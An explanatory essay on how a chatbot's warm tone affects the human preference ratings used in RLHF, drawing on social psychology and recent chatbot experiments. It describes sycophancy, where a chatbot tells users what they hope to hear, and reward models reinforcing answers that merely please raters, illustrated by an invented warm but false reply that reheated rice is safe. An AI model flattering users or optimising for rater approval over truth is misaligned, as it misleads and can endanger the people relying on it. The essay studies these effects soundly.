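# Warmth, Competence and Accuracy in the Human Ratings That Train Chatbots

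## Warmth, competence and how a preference label is made

Once a chatbot's language model can predict text and follow instructions, its developers show human raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The record of each choice is called a preference label. The developers then use these labels to train the chatbot to produce more answers of the kind that raters prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is most useful where no automatic check can distinguish a good answer from a bad one.

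Social psychologists hold that people judge a speaker on two qualities, warmth and competence. Warmth is the impression that the speaker is friendly and well-meaning; in a chatbot's answer it comes from tone, empathy and encouragement. Competence is the impression that the speaker is able and knowledgeable. One impression can influence the other, so a rater might mistake a friendly answer for a well-informed one and reward it for knowledge it doesn't contain. Competence in this sense differs from accuracy, because an answer can sound expert and still be false. Accuracy is whether the claims in an answer are true, which someone establishes by checking them.

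### Two dimensions of an impression

The two qualities come from the stereotype content model, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues proposed in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002) to explain why stereotypes of different groups differ in kind. They start from the idea that someone who meets a stranger wants to know what the stranger intends towards them and how well the stranger could carry out that intention. Warmth is the judgement of the stranger's intent, and competence is the judgement of their ability.

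In their first full study, 73 students and 38 other adults rated 23 social groups on five-point scales. The competence scale averaged ratings of how competent, confident, independent, competitive and intelligent a group seemed, and the warmth scale averaged ratings of how tolerant, warm, good-natured and sincere it seemed. The researchers chose these traits using factor analysis, a statistical method that estimates how many separate judgements lie behind a set of correlated ratings. The groups spread out along both dimensions, and many stereotypes were mixed, high on one and low on the other. The model's standard examples are elderly people, seen as kind but not capable, and rich people, seen as capable but cold. Raters tended to give high-status groups high competence ratings, and they gave low warmth ratings to groups that seemed to compete with their own.

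Mixed stereotypes suggest that seeing someone as warm need not make them seem more competent, and in some comparisons psychologists find that it makes them seem less so. Fiske and colleagues caution in a footnote that seeing a target as warm is different from feeling warmly towards it. This distinction matters a good deal for chatbots because a rater can notice that an answer is friendly and find the friendliness tiresome.

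The participants in that study reported how American society views whole groups, so separate evidence is needed on whether the same two dimensions govern reactions to software. Two researchers offered some in 2024. They took 22,056 votes on 17 chatbots, cast in April and May 2023 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better reply. The researchers measured how lopsided the voting was for each pair of chatbots, then used multidimensional scaling to place the chatbots on a map where the distances between them match those differences as closely as possible. A two-dimensional map fitted the votes better than a single line from worst to best, and accounted for 89% of the variation in the differences. A third dimension added little, though the researchers acknowledged that someone else reading the same plot might keep it.

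To interpret the map's directions, the researchers compared each chatbot's position with proxies for competence and warmth. They used scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning for competence, and software measurements of politeness, gratitude, caring and similar traits in the chatbot's replies for warmth. The competence measures correlated with position at 0.79 on average and the warmth measures at 0.40. Competence also matched the overall preference ranking more closely than warmth did. These results fit the two-dimensional theory, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not ask voters for their impressions of the chatbots. The researchers also chose which traits to look for, and 17 chatbots make a small sample.

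### From two answers to a label

In an invented example, a user asks whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat after reheating. The chatbot produces two answers. The warm one reads, "Great question, and well done for not wanting to waste food! Yes, you'll be fine. Just reheat it until it's steaming all the way through, and enjoy your lunch." The plain one reads, "No. Throw it away. Bacteria in rice can make a toxin at room temperature, and reheating does not destroy it."

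The plain answer is right. *Bacillus cereus* is a soil bacterium whose spores survive ordinary cooking. In rice that cools slowly, the spores can germinate, and the growing bacteria can release a toxin that causes vomiting one to six hours after a meal. Kharel, Koviack and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Foodborne Illness*, report that inactivating this toxin takes more than 80 minutes at 121°C, far beyond what a pan or a microwave oven delivers, and they advise against leaving cooked food at room temperature for more than two hours. The British Food Standards Agency's *Safe Method* for rice also warns caterers that reheating will not get rid of the toxins. The warm answer is tempting because it is half right, in that thorough reheating kills the growing bacteria but does not destroy the toxin.

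A rater sees two answers side by side and picks one. The rater may be a paid worker following long written instructions, or an ordinary user whom the chatbot has shown two replies. Many companies ask for a graded judgement, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", sometimes with the option of a tie. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly reduce these grades to a binary signal before training, with one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the other, and both may be wrong.

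Outsiders know little about how this works in the leading chatbots. Lambert notes that as of 2026 no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The balance between labels from humans and labels from other AI systems is also unknown for the latest models.

Developers next use the labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. It is usually a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The chatbot then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to raise its scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the original chatbot. From this point no human looks at the individual answers, so training reinforces whatever raises the score, even when the answer doesn't deserve it.

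### Scores, probabilities and odds

The link between labels and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write rA for the score of answer A and rB for the score of answer B. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the reward model scores the plain rice answer at 1.5 and the warm one at 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so it predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will choose the plain answer. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, "not a law of nature"; it worked in early RLHF and developers kept it.

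Training uses the formula in reverse to infer scores from choices. Each label has a loss, −log P, where P is the probability that the current scores gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, a rater who picks the plain answer produces a loss of 0.31. One who picks the warm answer produces a loss of 1.31, and this larger loss shifts the scores more. If 100 people rate this pair and 40 choose the warm answer, the total loss is smallest when the formula also gives the warm answer a probability of 40%. The plain answer then leads by log(60/40), or about 0.41, which is the raters' split expressed as a gap in scores.

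Researchers who study such labels often report odds ratios, which follow directly from the Bradley–Terry model. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In the model, the odds that A beats B equal exp(rA − rB), so a score gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. If a friendlier tone adds 0.2 to an answer's score and changes nothing else, it multiplies the odds that a rater chooses that answer by exp(0.2), or about 1.22, whatever the odds were before. That factor is the odds ratio, and a value of 1 would mean that tone had no effect. An odds ratio of 1.22 raises the friendlier of two otherwise equal answers from 50% of choices to 55%, and the warm rice answer from 27% to 31%.

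### Three reasons for choosing the warm answer

A rater who picks the warm rice answer may simply like it. She may know that the plain answer is correct and still prefer to read something encouraging, or she may think that kindness in a chatbot matters more than a point of food safety. One can disagree with her priorities, but her belief about the rice is correct, and the tone has not changed it.

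A different rater picks the warm answer because its friendly tone makes him think it is the accurate one. This is a halo effect, a rating error in which an impression of one quality, or of the whole, shifts the rating of another quality. Some raters will already have believed that heat makes any food safe, and they would choose "yes" in any tone. They are wrong about rice, but the tone did not cause their mistake, so it is not a halo effect. To demonstrate a halo effect, a researcher has to change the tone, keep the claims the same and see whether judged accuracy changes. A change in the rating of one dimension caused by an experimental change in the other is called a cross-effect.

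Anyone who asks whether last night's rice is still good would like the answer to be yes, and a rater may reward the warm answer for saying so. That answer is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or praises the user where truth or good judgement does not warrant it. Sycophancy and warmth often occur together, as they do here, but either can occur alone. A curt "Yes, if reheated" would be sycophantic without being warm, while "I'm sorry, I know it's a waste, but please throw it out" is warm but isn't what the user wanted to hear. Who does the rating may also matter, because users who label answers to their own questions have a stake in the reply that a hired stranger lacks. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman with the idea, lists among the field's open questions whether someone other than the prompt's author should do the labelling to avoid sycophancy.

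Of the three reasons, only the mistaken belief caused by the tone is a halo effect. A rater can have more than one of these reasons at once.

### True halo and halo as an error

A rater who treats warmth as a sign of accuracy is not always making a mistake. Psychologists who study job ratings have long faced a similar problem. If a supervisor gives the same employees high marks for punctuality and for care, a general good impression may have raised both marks, or careful people may really be more punctual. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error in performance ratings*, distinguish true halo, the actual correlation between the qualities, from halo error, the effect of a rater's general impression on the ratings of specific qualities.

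In principle, subtraction can separate them. Tallarigo (1988), in *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-Based Performance Evaluations*, defines halo error as the correlation between two sets of ratings minus the correlation between the true levels of the qualities rated. If ratings of punctuality and care correlate at 0.6 and the real qualities at 0.4, the error is 0.2. The error is negative when raters distinguish too sharply between qualities that do go together. The true levels are hard to get. In the procedure Tallarigo describes, experts decide in advance how good each performance should be, someone writes and films scripts to match, and experts then study the tapes and rate them at length.

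Few workplaces can do that, and a correlation between ratings proves little without the true levels. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, a critical review from 1993, found true and illusory halo so confounded in existing research that it proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied studies. Researchers also can't infer true halo from the ratings themselves. In the experiment behind *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes that differed widely in how strongly the qualities were actually correlated, and only extreme differences produced reliable differences in the ratings. Solomonson and Lance found that the size of halo error was unrelated to the size of true halo. Their raters seemed to draw independently on what they remembered seeing and on a general impression.

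The 2024 analysis of Chatbot Arena votes gives little support for a true halo between warmth and accuracy in chatbots. Such a halo could arise if companies that put more work into a chatbot made it both kinder and more often right. A friendly tone would then be a fair clue to accuracy in general, though a misleading one in the rice example. Across the 17 chatbots in the analysis, the correlation between warmth and competence was −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of that size, and the most competent chatbots showed middling warmth. Those are averages for whole chatbots, but developers mostly collect labels on answers from a single chatbot or its close relatives, where the relation could be different. Researchers here have an advantage over the psychologists with their videotapes because they can often look up whether a claim is true.

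The label doesn't show why a rater chose an answer. Each row of the table describes a rater with a single reason for choosing the warm "yes". The raters who like warmth or reward agreement know the facts about rice. The last column assumes that the two answers swap tones, so the plain answer says yes and the warm one says no.

| Reason for the choice | Overall label | Which answer the rater would call more accurate | Overall label after the tones swap |
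|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a warm tone | Warm "yes" | Plain "no" | Warm "no" |
| Takes warmth for accuracy (halo) | Warm "yes" | Warm "yes" | Warm "no" |
| Rewards agreement with the user's hope (sycophancy) | Warm "yes" | Plain "no" | Plain "yes" |
| Already believed that reheating works | Warm "yes" | Warm "yes" | Plain "yes" |

All four raters give the same preference label, which is what developers train on. A separate question about accuracy would split them into two pairs, and swapping the tones would split them into two different pairs, so it takes both to tell all four apart. A graded scale would add only how strongly each rater felt. Written instructions might tell raters to put truth before tone, but Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the same course, leaves open whether raters follow their instructions or their own values. The same lecture lists honesty, tone, helpfulness, length and taste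 among the things a reward model has to compress into one number. If 40 raters in 100 choose the warm rice answer, the reward model fits the same gap of 0.41 whether all 40 liked its tone or all 40 came to believe that the rice was safe.

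## What social psychology predicts when people compare two answers

A friendly tone could make an answer seem more or less accurate to a rater. If raters show a halo effect, the friendlier answer will seem more accurate. Psychologists have also found the reverse, called the compensation effect, in which people comparing two people or groups see the warmer one as less competent. The experiments behind the two findings gave people different tasks, so a prediction about chatbot answers depends on which task is more like choosing the preferred answer.

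### Halo in judgements of one person

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, in a paper on ratings of military officers. *Procedures in employment psychology* gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.64 with his ratings for character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. The book treats these traits as unrelated and so attributes the correlations to the judge. Some of the correlation may have been true halo, meaning that the traits really did occur together, but it is hard to see why more intelligent cadets should have had much better physiques.

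Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, used an experiment instead of correlations. They filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. In one he was enthusiastic about his subject and respectful of his students. In the other he was cold and rigid, and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one version, then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

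Students' liking for him averaged 5.48 on an eight-point scale after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Viewers of the warm version were about evenly divided on his accent, and an overwhelming majority of those who saw the cold version disliked it. He might have smiled more when playing the warm part, so the researchers showed the films without sound to another 34 students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions.

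The students were unaware of any of this. The researchers asked 34 of them whether their liking for the instructor had affected how they rated his features, and most said that it had not. They asked another 56 whether his features had affected their liking. Those who had seen the cold version said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. They had cause and effect reversed, since the researchers had varied his behaviour. In conversation afterwards, most students still denied any influence, some heatedly. Telling raters like these to ignore tone might achieve little, because they would say that they already ignore it.

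Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak form of the halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people who like someone assume the best about qualities they know little about. In the strong form, liking changes their judgement of things they can see clearly, such as a man's face. The weak form would be enough to mislead a rater who doesn't know whether reheating destroys the toxin in rice, because she would assume that a friendly answer is correct.

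The experiment is weaker evidence about how people judge accuracy than its fame suggests. Nobody rated the instructor's competence, and the appeal of an accent is a matter of taste, with no correct answer. He also expressed different views on teaching in the two films, so students may have disliked his opinions as much as his manner.

Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1974 experiment in which Landy and Sigall asked male students to evaluate an essay. The students rated it higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed an unattractive woman had, especially if the essay was poor. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, researchers told some people that a lecturer was warm and others that he was cold. Those who expected a warm man rated him the more effective teacher, and it made no difference whether the researchers introduced him as a professor of social psychology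 or of physical education. Effective teaching is close to competence, though it arguably includes a friendly manner.

### Compensation between two targets

The main evidence for the opposite prediction begins with *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment* (Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues, 2005). The researchers described the behaviour of two unfamiliar groups, or of two individuals, making one clearly more competent while leaving the warmth of both ambiguous. Participants rated the more competent one as colder. When the researchers varied warmth instead, participants rated the warmer one as less competent. The larger the difference a participant saw between the two on one quality, the larger the opposite difference they saw on the other.

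Schmitz and Yzerbyt note in *Direct and indirect dimensional compensation* that the effect was somewhat stronger when the researchers varied competence than when they varied warmth. An experiment on a chatbot's tone varies warmth, so it should produce the weaker effect.

Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt (2009), in *You want to appear competent?*, tested how people judge groups when they have solid information about both warmth and competence. They gave 79 students cards describing acts by members of a Green group and a Blue group, with eight acts per group bearing on competence and eight on warmth. Half the students read about one group that was competent and warm and another that was neither. The other half read about one group that was competent but cold and another that was warm but less competent. The competent group always had six competent acts and two incompetent ones, but students rated its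 competence higher when it was cold (2.89 on a scale from −4 to 4) than when it was warm (1.99).

In an earlier pretest, people who rated the acts one by one tended to see a kind act as somewhat competent too. The materials therefore favoured a halo, if anything, but a trade-off appeared when people used the acts to compare two groups.

Compensation seems to be specific to warmth and competence, perhaps because people are used to thinking of them as alternatives. Yzerbyt, Kervyn de Meerendré and Judd varied the warmth or competence of groups and asked how healthy their members seemed. The warmer or more competent group also seemed healthier, which is a halo effect rather than compensation.

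### One target or two

*Social Judgment*, In-Mind's summary of this research, reports that people who judge an individual as warm tend to see that person as competent too, but that they trade warmth off against competence when they think about groups. However, the 2005 experiments also found this trade-off, called compensation, between pairs of individuals, which suggests that it comes from comparing. Judd and colleagues called comparison "necessary" for the effect.

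That turned out to be too strong. In *An advantage of appearing mean or lazy*, Kervyn, Bergsieker and colleagues (2016) asked 80 undergraduates to form an impression of one man from five adjectives. One was always "industrious", and the other four were either warm (such as good-natured and sociable) or cold (such as disagreeable and irritable). Students rated the cold man's competence at 6.70 on a nine-point scale and the warm man's at 6.13. In a second experiment, "competent" replaced "industrious", and the ratings were 6.94 for the cold man and 6.18 for the warm one. The researchers suggest that people compare even a lone stranger with an ordinary person they have in mind.

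This seems to conflict with the finding that a warm lecturer seemed a better teacher. The amount and kind of information may explain part of the difference. The students in 2016 read only one word about the man's ability and four emphatic words about his warmth. Someone who reads that a disagreeable man is industrious may suppose that he must be very good at his job. Friendliness also helps someone teach more directly than it helps someone be "conscientious" or "gifted", two of the traits on which the students rated the man's competence. Judging one target at a time makes a halo effect more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

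The order of the questions matters too. Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt (2019), in *The complexity of relations between dimensions of social perception*, asked people to rate photographs of faces for intelligence and warmth. In one study, 68 people rated all 50 faces on one quality before starting on the other. The researchers expected this to encourage comparisons between faces, with a general liking for a face raising both ratings. In the other study, people rated each face on both qualities before moving to the next, which invites them to compare the two qualities in the same face. The association between the faces' average intelligence and warmth ratings changed sign between the two studies.

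In both studies, people who gave generous ratings for intelligence also gave generous ratings for warmth. This pattern can come from how someone uses a rating scale, even if it reflects no belief about a particular face. Pooling everyone's ratings into a single correlation would mix this habit with people's judgments of the faces, and could completely hide a trade-off between warmth and intelligence.

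### What kind of comparison a preference label is

Psychologists find compensation most often when people make comparisons, and a preference label records a comparison, so halo may not govern the labels. Compensation may not govern them either, because choosing the better of two answers differs from the compensation experiments in several ways.

The most obvious difference is in what raters are asked. Participants in those experiments rated both targets on both qualities, while a rater who gives a preference label only says which reply is better, and can do so from a general impression without weighing friendliness against knowledge. The face studies suggest that relying on a general impression makes a halo effect more likely. They also suggest that asking about tone and accuracy side by side to get better labels might create a trade-off that the single question would not have produced.

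Raters may also lack the motives for compensation. Schmitz and Yzerbyt list four: keeping relations between groups harmonious, seeing the world as fair, protecting one's own group's standing, and not appearing prejudiced. Most of these hardly apply to someone judging two drafts from the same chatbot, though a sense of fairness might still lead a rater to credit the kind draft with warmth and the blunt one with cleverness. In one of their experiments, observers with no stake in either of two unknown groups compensated both in their stated ratings and in a test based on reaction times, so the effect is not just politeness. It is still unclear whether it extends to paragraphs of text.

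The prediction also depends on what raters take accuracy to be. If they treat it as a sign of the speaker's ability, it belongs to competence, and a comparison could lower the warmer answer's accuracy rating. But psychologists often count honesty and trustworthiness as part of warmth, as Judd and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper. A rater who thinks of a true answer as an honest one might therefore see the friendlier answer as more accurate because it seems better-intentioned. Accuracy could also behave like healthiness, a third quality that gains from a good impression. The wording of the question could matter too, since asking which answer is more trustworthy seems more likely to produce a halo than asking which shows more expertise.

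Finally, the 2005 experiments left the second quality ambiguous, whereas an answer contains claims that a rater can assess. A food scientist can judge the two rice answers by their claims and doesn't need to infer accuracy from tone, but a rater who knows nothing about *Bacillus cereus* is much closer to the position of the participants in those experiments.

### Whether warmth counts for more

Even if an answer's tone did not affect how accurate raters thought it was, they might still give warmth more weight than accuracy in their overall choice. In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argue that people judge intent before ability, because a social animal must determine at once whether another is friend or foe. On this account, warmth also carries more weight than competence, because it determines whether the other's ability is welcome or dangerous.

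An experiment with software players shows how strong this priority can be. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had people play a game called Coins with them. A player earns a point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses two points. The researchers trained some software players to be selfish and others to be considerate, and made some of each clumsy by replacing half their moves with random ones. In the first study, 101 people played with all four kinds and stated a preference between each pair.

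The warmer people found a partner relative to the alternative, the more likely they were to prefer it (odds ratio 2.23). They also tended to prefer the partner that seemed less competent (odds ratio 0.78). A version with no negative scores gave similar results (2.63 for warmth and 0.81 for competence). In a third study, 301 people each met a single partner and then chose whether to play another round with it or alone. Perceived warmth again predicted the choice (odds ratio 2.10), but perceived competence had no detectable effect.

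McKee and colleagues had not expected people to favour less competent partners and left the explanation open. The reason may be that a selfish partner who plays well takes more of the participant's coins, and participants did prefer the clumsy selfish partner to the efficient one. If so, the result has little bearing on advice, because someone who asks a chatbot whether rice is safe has no reason to fear its knowledge of microbiology.

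The theory also implies an exception. If ability matters because it determines how well someone can carry out an intention, it should matter most when the judge doesn't doubt the intention and needs the job done. A person choosing an electrician seldom wonders whether either candidate means harm, and mostly wants to know who will wire the kitchen correctly. Most requests to a chatbot look more like hiring an electrician than playing a game of Coins. The analysis of Chatbot Arena votes fits this idea, since measures of competence matched the preference ranking more closely than measures of warmth did.

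By the same reasoning, competence should matter more to users, who bear the consequences of a wrong answer, than to hired raters, who lose nothing by choosing one unless someone audits their work. But users who need an accurate answer may not be able to recognise it. A user who asks about rice, for example, does so because he doesn't know the answer.

### What a hurried rater can see

Friendliness is visible in the wording. The reader can tell within a second that the first rice answer is warm from "Great question", "well done" and an exclamation mark, but she can't tell from the wording whether reheating destroys the toxin. "Reheating destroys it" and "reheating does not destroy it" look almost alike, so to choose between them she has to know the fact already or look it up. If she has a few minutes for each pair, and each answer makes several claims, she will probably check some and guess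 the rest.

Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, provide a rough measure of how much easier warmth is to read from words than competence. They had three small language models write messages as if from users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", using 131 traits related to warmth and 104 related to competence. Each model wrote 274,830 messages. They then trained bag-of-words classifiers, which register the words in a message but ignore their order, to recover the traits. The classifiers' F1 score, a standard measure of classifier performance, was nearly 20% higher for warmth than for competence.

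The researchers think this is partly because warm and cold messages use different words, while competence shows more in style, which a list of words captures poorly. The gap was smaller when they trained classifiers on the language models' internal representations of the messages. The best scores were then between 75 and 90 for warmth and between 75 and 85 for competence. Human readers also found warmth easier to recognize. Four language researchers compared pairs of messages and said which seemed warmer or more competent. Their agreement with the intended trait was 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

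This evidence bears only indirectly on raters. The messages were imitations of users' requests, and they were assessed by a word-counting classifier and four specialists rather than by people in a hurry. In one respect the study probably understates the problem, because it measured how competent a writer seemed, not whether what the writer said was true. A message full of spelling mistakes reveals a low-competence writer, but chatbots rarely misspell words, so two of their answers can look equally expert when one is wrong.

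A rater in a hurry can judge an answer's warmth much more easily than its accuracy, so she may assume a warm answer is accurate without checking. Giving her time to check should weaken this halo effect far more than it weakens any preference she has for kindness itself.

### Predictions for three rating tasks

Liking and judged accuracy can have opposite effects on a preference label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters' liking for a warm tone adds 0.3 to an answer's score in the Bradley–Terry model. If the tone also makes the answer seem less accurate, and this lowers the score by 0.2, the net gain is 0.1. The warm version then beats a plain version with the same claims between 52 and 53 times in 100. If the tone instead makes the answer seem more accurate, and this raises the score by 0.2, the net gain is 0.5 and the warm version wins about 62 times in 100. Raters choose the warm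 version more often in both cases, although their beliefs about the facts have moved in opposite directions. If seeming less accurate lowered the score by 0.3, the labels would show no effect of tone.

The predictions in the table apply when a researcher makes an answer warmer without changing its claims, and asks raters about accuracy separately from their overall rating or choice. When raters choose between two answers, one is the warm version and the other is the plain version. The middle row is the least certain and the closest to how developers collect most preference labels.

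| Task | Effect of warmth on judged accuracy | Effect of warmth on the overall rating or choice | Result that would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one answer | Probably a rise, largest when the rater doesn't know the subject | A rise, from halo and from liking the tone | The warm version seems less accurate, as the warm man seemed less competent in 2016 |
| Choosing between two answers | A rise if the rater relies on a general impression; a fall if the rater sets friendliness against expertise | Probably a modest advantage for the warm version, which compensation could cancel | The warm version loses consistently among raters who say that they like its tone and judge it no less accurate |
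| Choosing between two answers after checking the facts | Little or none for claims that the check has settled | An advantage for the warm version only among raters who like its tone | Raters still call the warm version more accurate after confirming that the claims are the same |

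## Experiments that vary a chatbot's tone

Several recent experiments vary a chatbot's tone and come close to directly testing for a halo effect. In some, participants rated the chatbot's competence or trustworthiness, while in others researchers recorded whether participants took its advice.

### Spillover between warmth and competence

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied both warmth and competence. They prompted Google's Gemini 2.0 model to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each, in all nine combinations. Each of 58 people had 18 conversations with the chatbot, two per combination, about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. After each combination, they rated the chatbot's warmth and competence, among other things, on seven-point scales.

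The table shows how the ratings changed when the prompt went from minimal to maximal. The last column gives each cross-effect divided by the same prompt's effect on the quality it was meant to change.

| Quality raised in the prompt | Change in perceived warmth | Change in perceived competence | Cross-effect as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +2.83 | +0.40 | 0.40/2.83, about 14% |
| Competence | +0.86 | +2.97 | 0.86/2.97, about 29% |

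Both cross-effects are positive, so these people showed a halo effect rather than compensation, even though each saw nine versions of the chatbot and could have compared them. The halo was about twice as strong from competence to warmth (29%) as from warmth to competence (14%). If the reported standard errors are right, the 29% could be from 20% to 38%, and the 14% from 4% to 24%. The true ranges are probably wider, because the statistical model accounted for differences in how generously people rate but not in how much a friendly tone sways them.

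Raising a chatbot's warmth from minimal to medium increased its perceived competence by 0.44, but raising it from medium to maximal made no detectable difference. People may have been penalizing coldness rather than rewarding warmth. If so, the effect might rarely show up in preference labels, because the two answers being compared usually come from similarly polite chatbots.

Kadambi and colleagues also tested two kinds of empathy on another 57 people. When a chatbot showed that it understood the user's state of mind, its competence rating rose by 0.80 points. When it seemed to share the user's feelings, the rating fell by 0.25 points, a change that was not statistically significant. A friendly answer can do both, but arguably only the first is a fair sign of ability, since a chatbot that has understood the user is better placed to help.

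Participants rated how useful the chatbot was, which is the experiment's closest measure to an overall verdict because they did not choose between alternatives. Maximal warmth raised perceived usefulness by 0.53, and maximal competence raised it by 3.02. However, the chatbot may have performed very poorly at the minimal level of competence, and raters choosing between two answers from a modern chatbot rarely see so large a gap in ability.

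It is also unclear how much of the 0.40 is a rating error. The prompts gave instructions about the content of the replies as well as their tone. A chatbot told to be cold may leave out an explanation or a useful suggestion, and people who then rate it as less competent are responding to a real difference. Most participants were young, with an average age of about 21 across the whole study, and many came from a university's pool of student volunteers. The study asked them how able the chatbot seemed, but not whether any particular claim was true.

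### The same answer in two tones

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, controlled the content more tightly. They produced neutral answers to six difficult factual questions, then had a chatbot rewrite them in a warm style. Each warm version opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.

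Each of 199 people saw three correct and three wrong answers, in random order and all in the same tone, and then chose from four options. They could question the chatbot further, search the web or ask another chatbot, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Because their task was to find the right answer, choosing the chatbot's option is closer to judging its accuracy than to saying they liked it.

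When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to choose its answer if it was warm (odds ratio 2.05, p = 0.030). The odds ratio was 1.93 (p = 0.057) when it was correct and 1.6 (p = 0.077) for all answers together. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers, the only one of the three to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. But the odds ratios for wrong and correct answers are almost the same, so the results give little reason to think that warmth has more effect when the chatbot is wrong. Both estimates are also imprecise, and the one for wrong answers could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.9.

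Warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right. This would be expected if a warm tone makes people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, because the gains and losses roughly cancel out when half the answers are correct. If a chatbot is usually right, a warm tone would make users slightly more accurate, as long as they would otherwise have doubted it.

The experiment doesn't show whether a warm tone also discourages people from checking. Warmth did not detectably change whether people sent the chatbot a message, opened another AI tool or visited an ordinary web page, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none.

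The analysis could also distort the estimated effect of warmth, because the statistical model held constant three things measured after people had seen the chatbot's answers: how confident they were in their own answer, how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot, and how much they trusted chatbots in general. Warmth may have changed all three. A simple comparison of agreement rates in the two groups would be easier to interpret.

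Only seven people mentioned the friendly tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot. Three counted it in the chatbot's favour and four against. Nisbett and Wilson's students were similarly unaware of what had swayed their ratings, but people may also leave tone out of a short written comment because it seems unimportant.

In a second experiment by the same researchers, warmth did not make the chatbot more persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to decide on a budget for flood barriers in an invented city. Participants read a recommendation from a group of experts, said whether they would approve it, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, using the same arguments whatever its tone. The warm version praised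 the user's questions and added emojis. For half the participants, the assistant also tailored its explanations to their job, studies or hobbies.

Without tailoring, the neutral assistant lowered confidence in the experts by 11.7 points and the warm one by 4.0, a difference of 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3). With tailoring, the warm assistant was 4.0 points more persuasive, but the interval includes zero. Warmth made no detectable difference on average across both halves of the experiment. The result without tailoring is therefore evidence that warmth can make an assistant less persuasive, but it doesn't show that warmth usually does.

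Warmth did not change what people decided, either. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used. Warmth also did not change how much they trusted the assistant. On a seven-point scale, the estimated effect on what the researchers call competent trust was −0.07, with an interval from about −0.33 to 0.19, which rules out all but a small increase. Despite its name, this scale covers whether the assistant is honest, unbiased and a source of integrity, which many psychologists would count as part of warmth. The researchers did not ask whether the assistant's arguments were sound.

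Yazan and colleagues suggest that the neutral assistant may have seemed cold but competent, which would be a form of compensation, or that praise may have made the warm one seem to be trying to persuade people. They tested neither explanation. It seems plausible to me that the second explains why the two experiments differ, since people have more reason to question the motives of an assistant that contradicts experts than of one that answers a quiz question.

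### Why agreement is a different treatment

Warmth changes only how a chatbot words its claims, while agreeing with the user changes the claims themselves. Experiments on sycophancy can still look like experiments on warmth, because a chatbot that takes the user's side seems friendly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied agreement and warmth separately in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in one of four disputes, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The chatbot's reply either took the participant's side or agreed with the forum's readers, and its style was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like.

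Agreement from the chatbot raised the rated quality of its reply by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, trust in its ability by 0.47 and trust in its integrity by 0.61. Style had no significant effect of its own on any of these ratings. Participants whose side the chatbot took also judged themselves about two points more in the right, and a warm style did not detectably change this effect. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Agreement again raised rated quality (by 0.46) and trust in the chatbot's ability (by 0.43).

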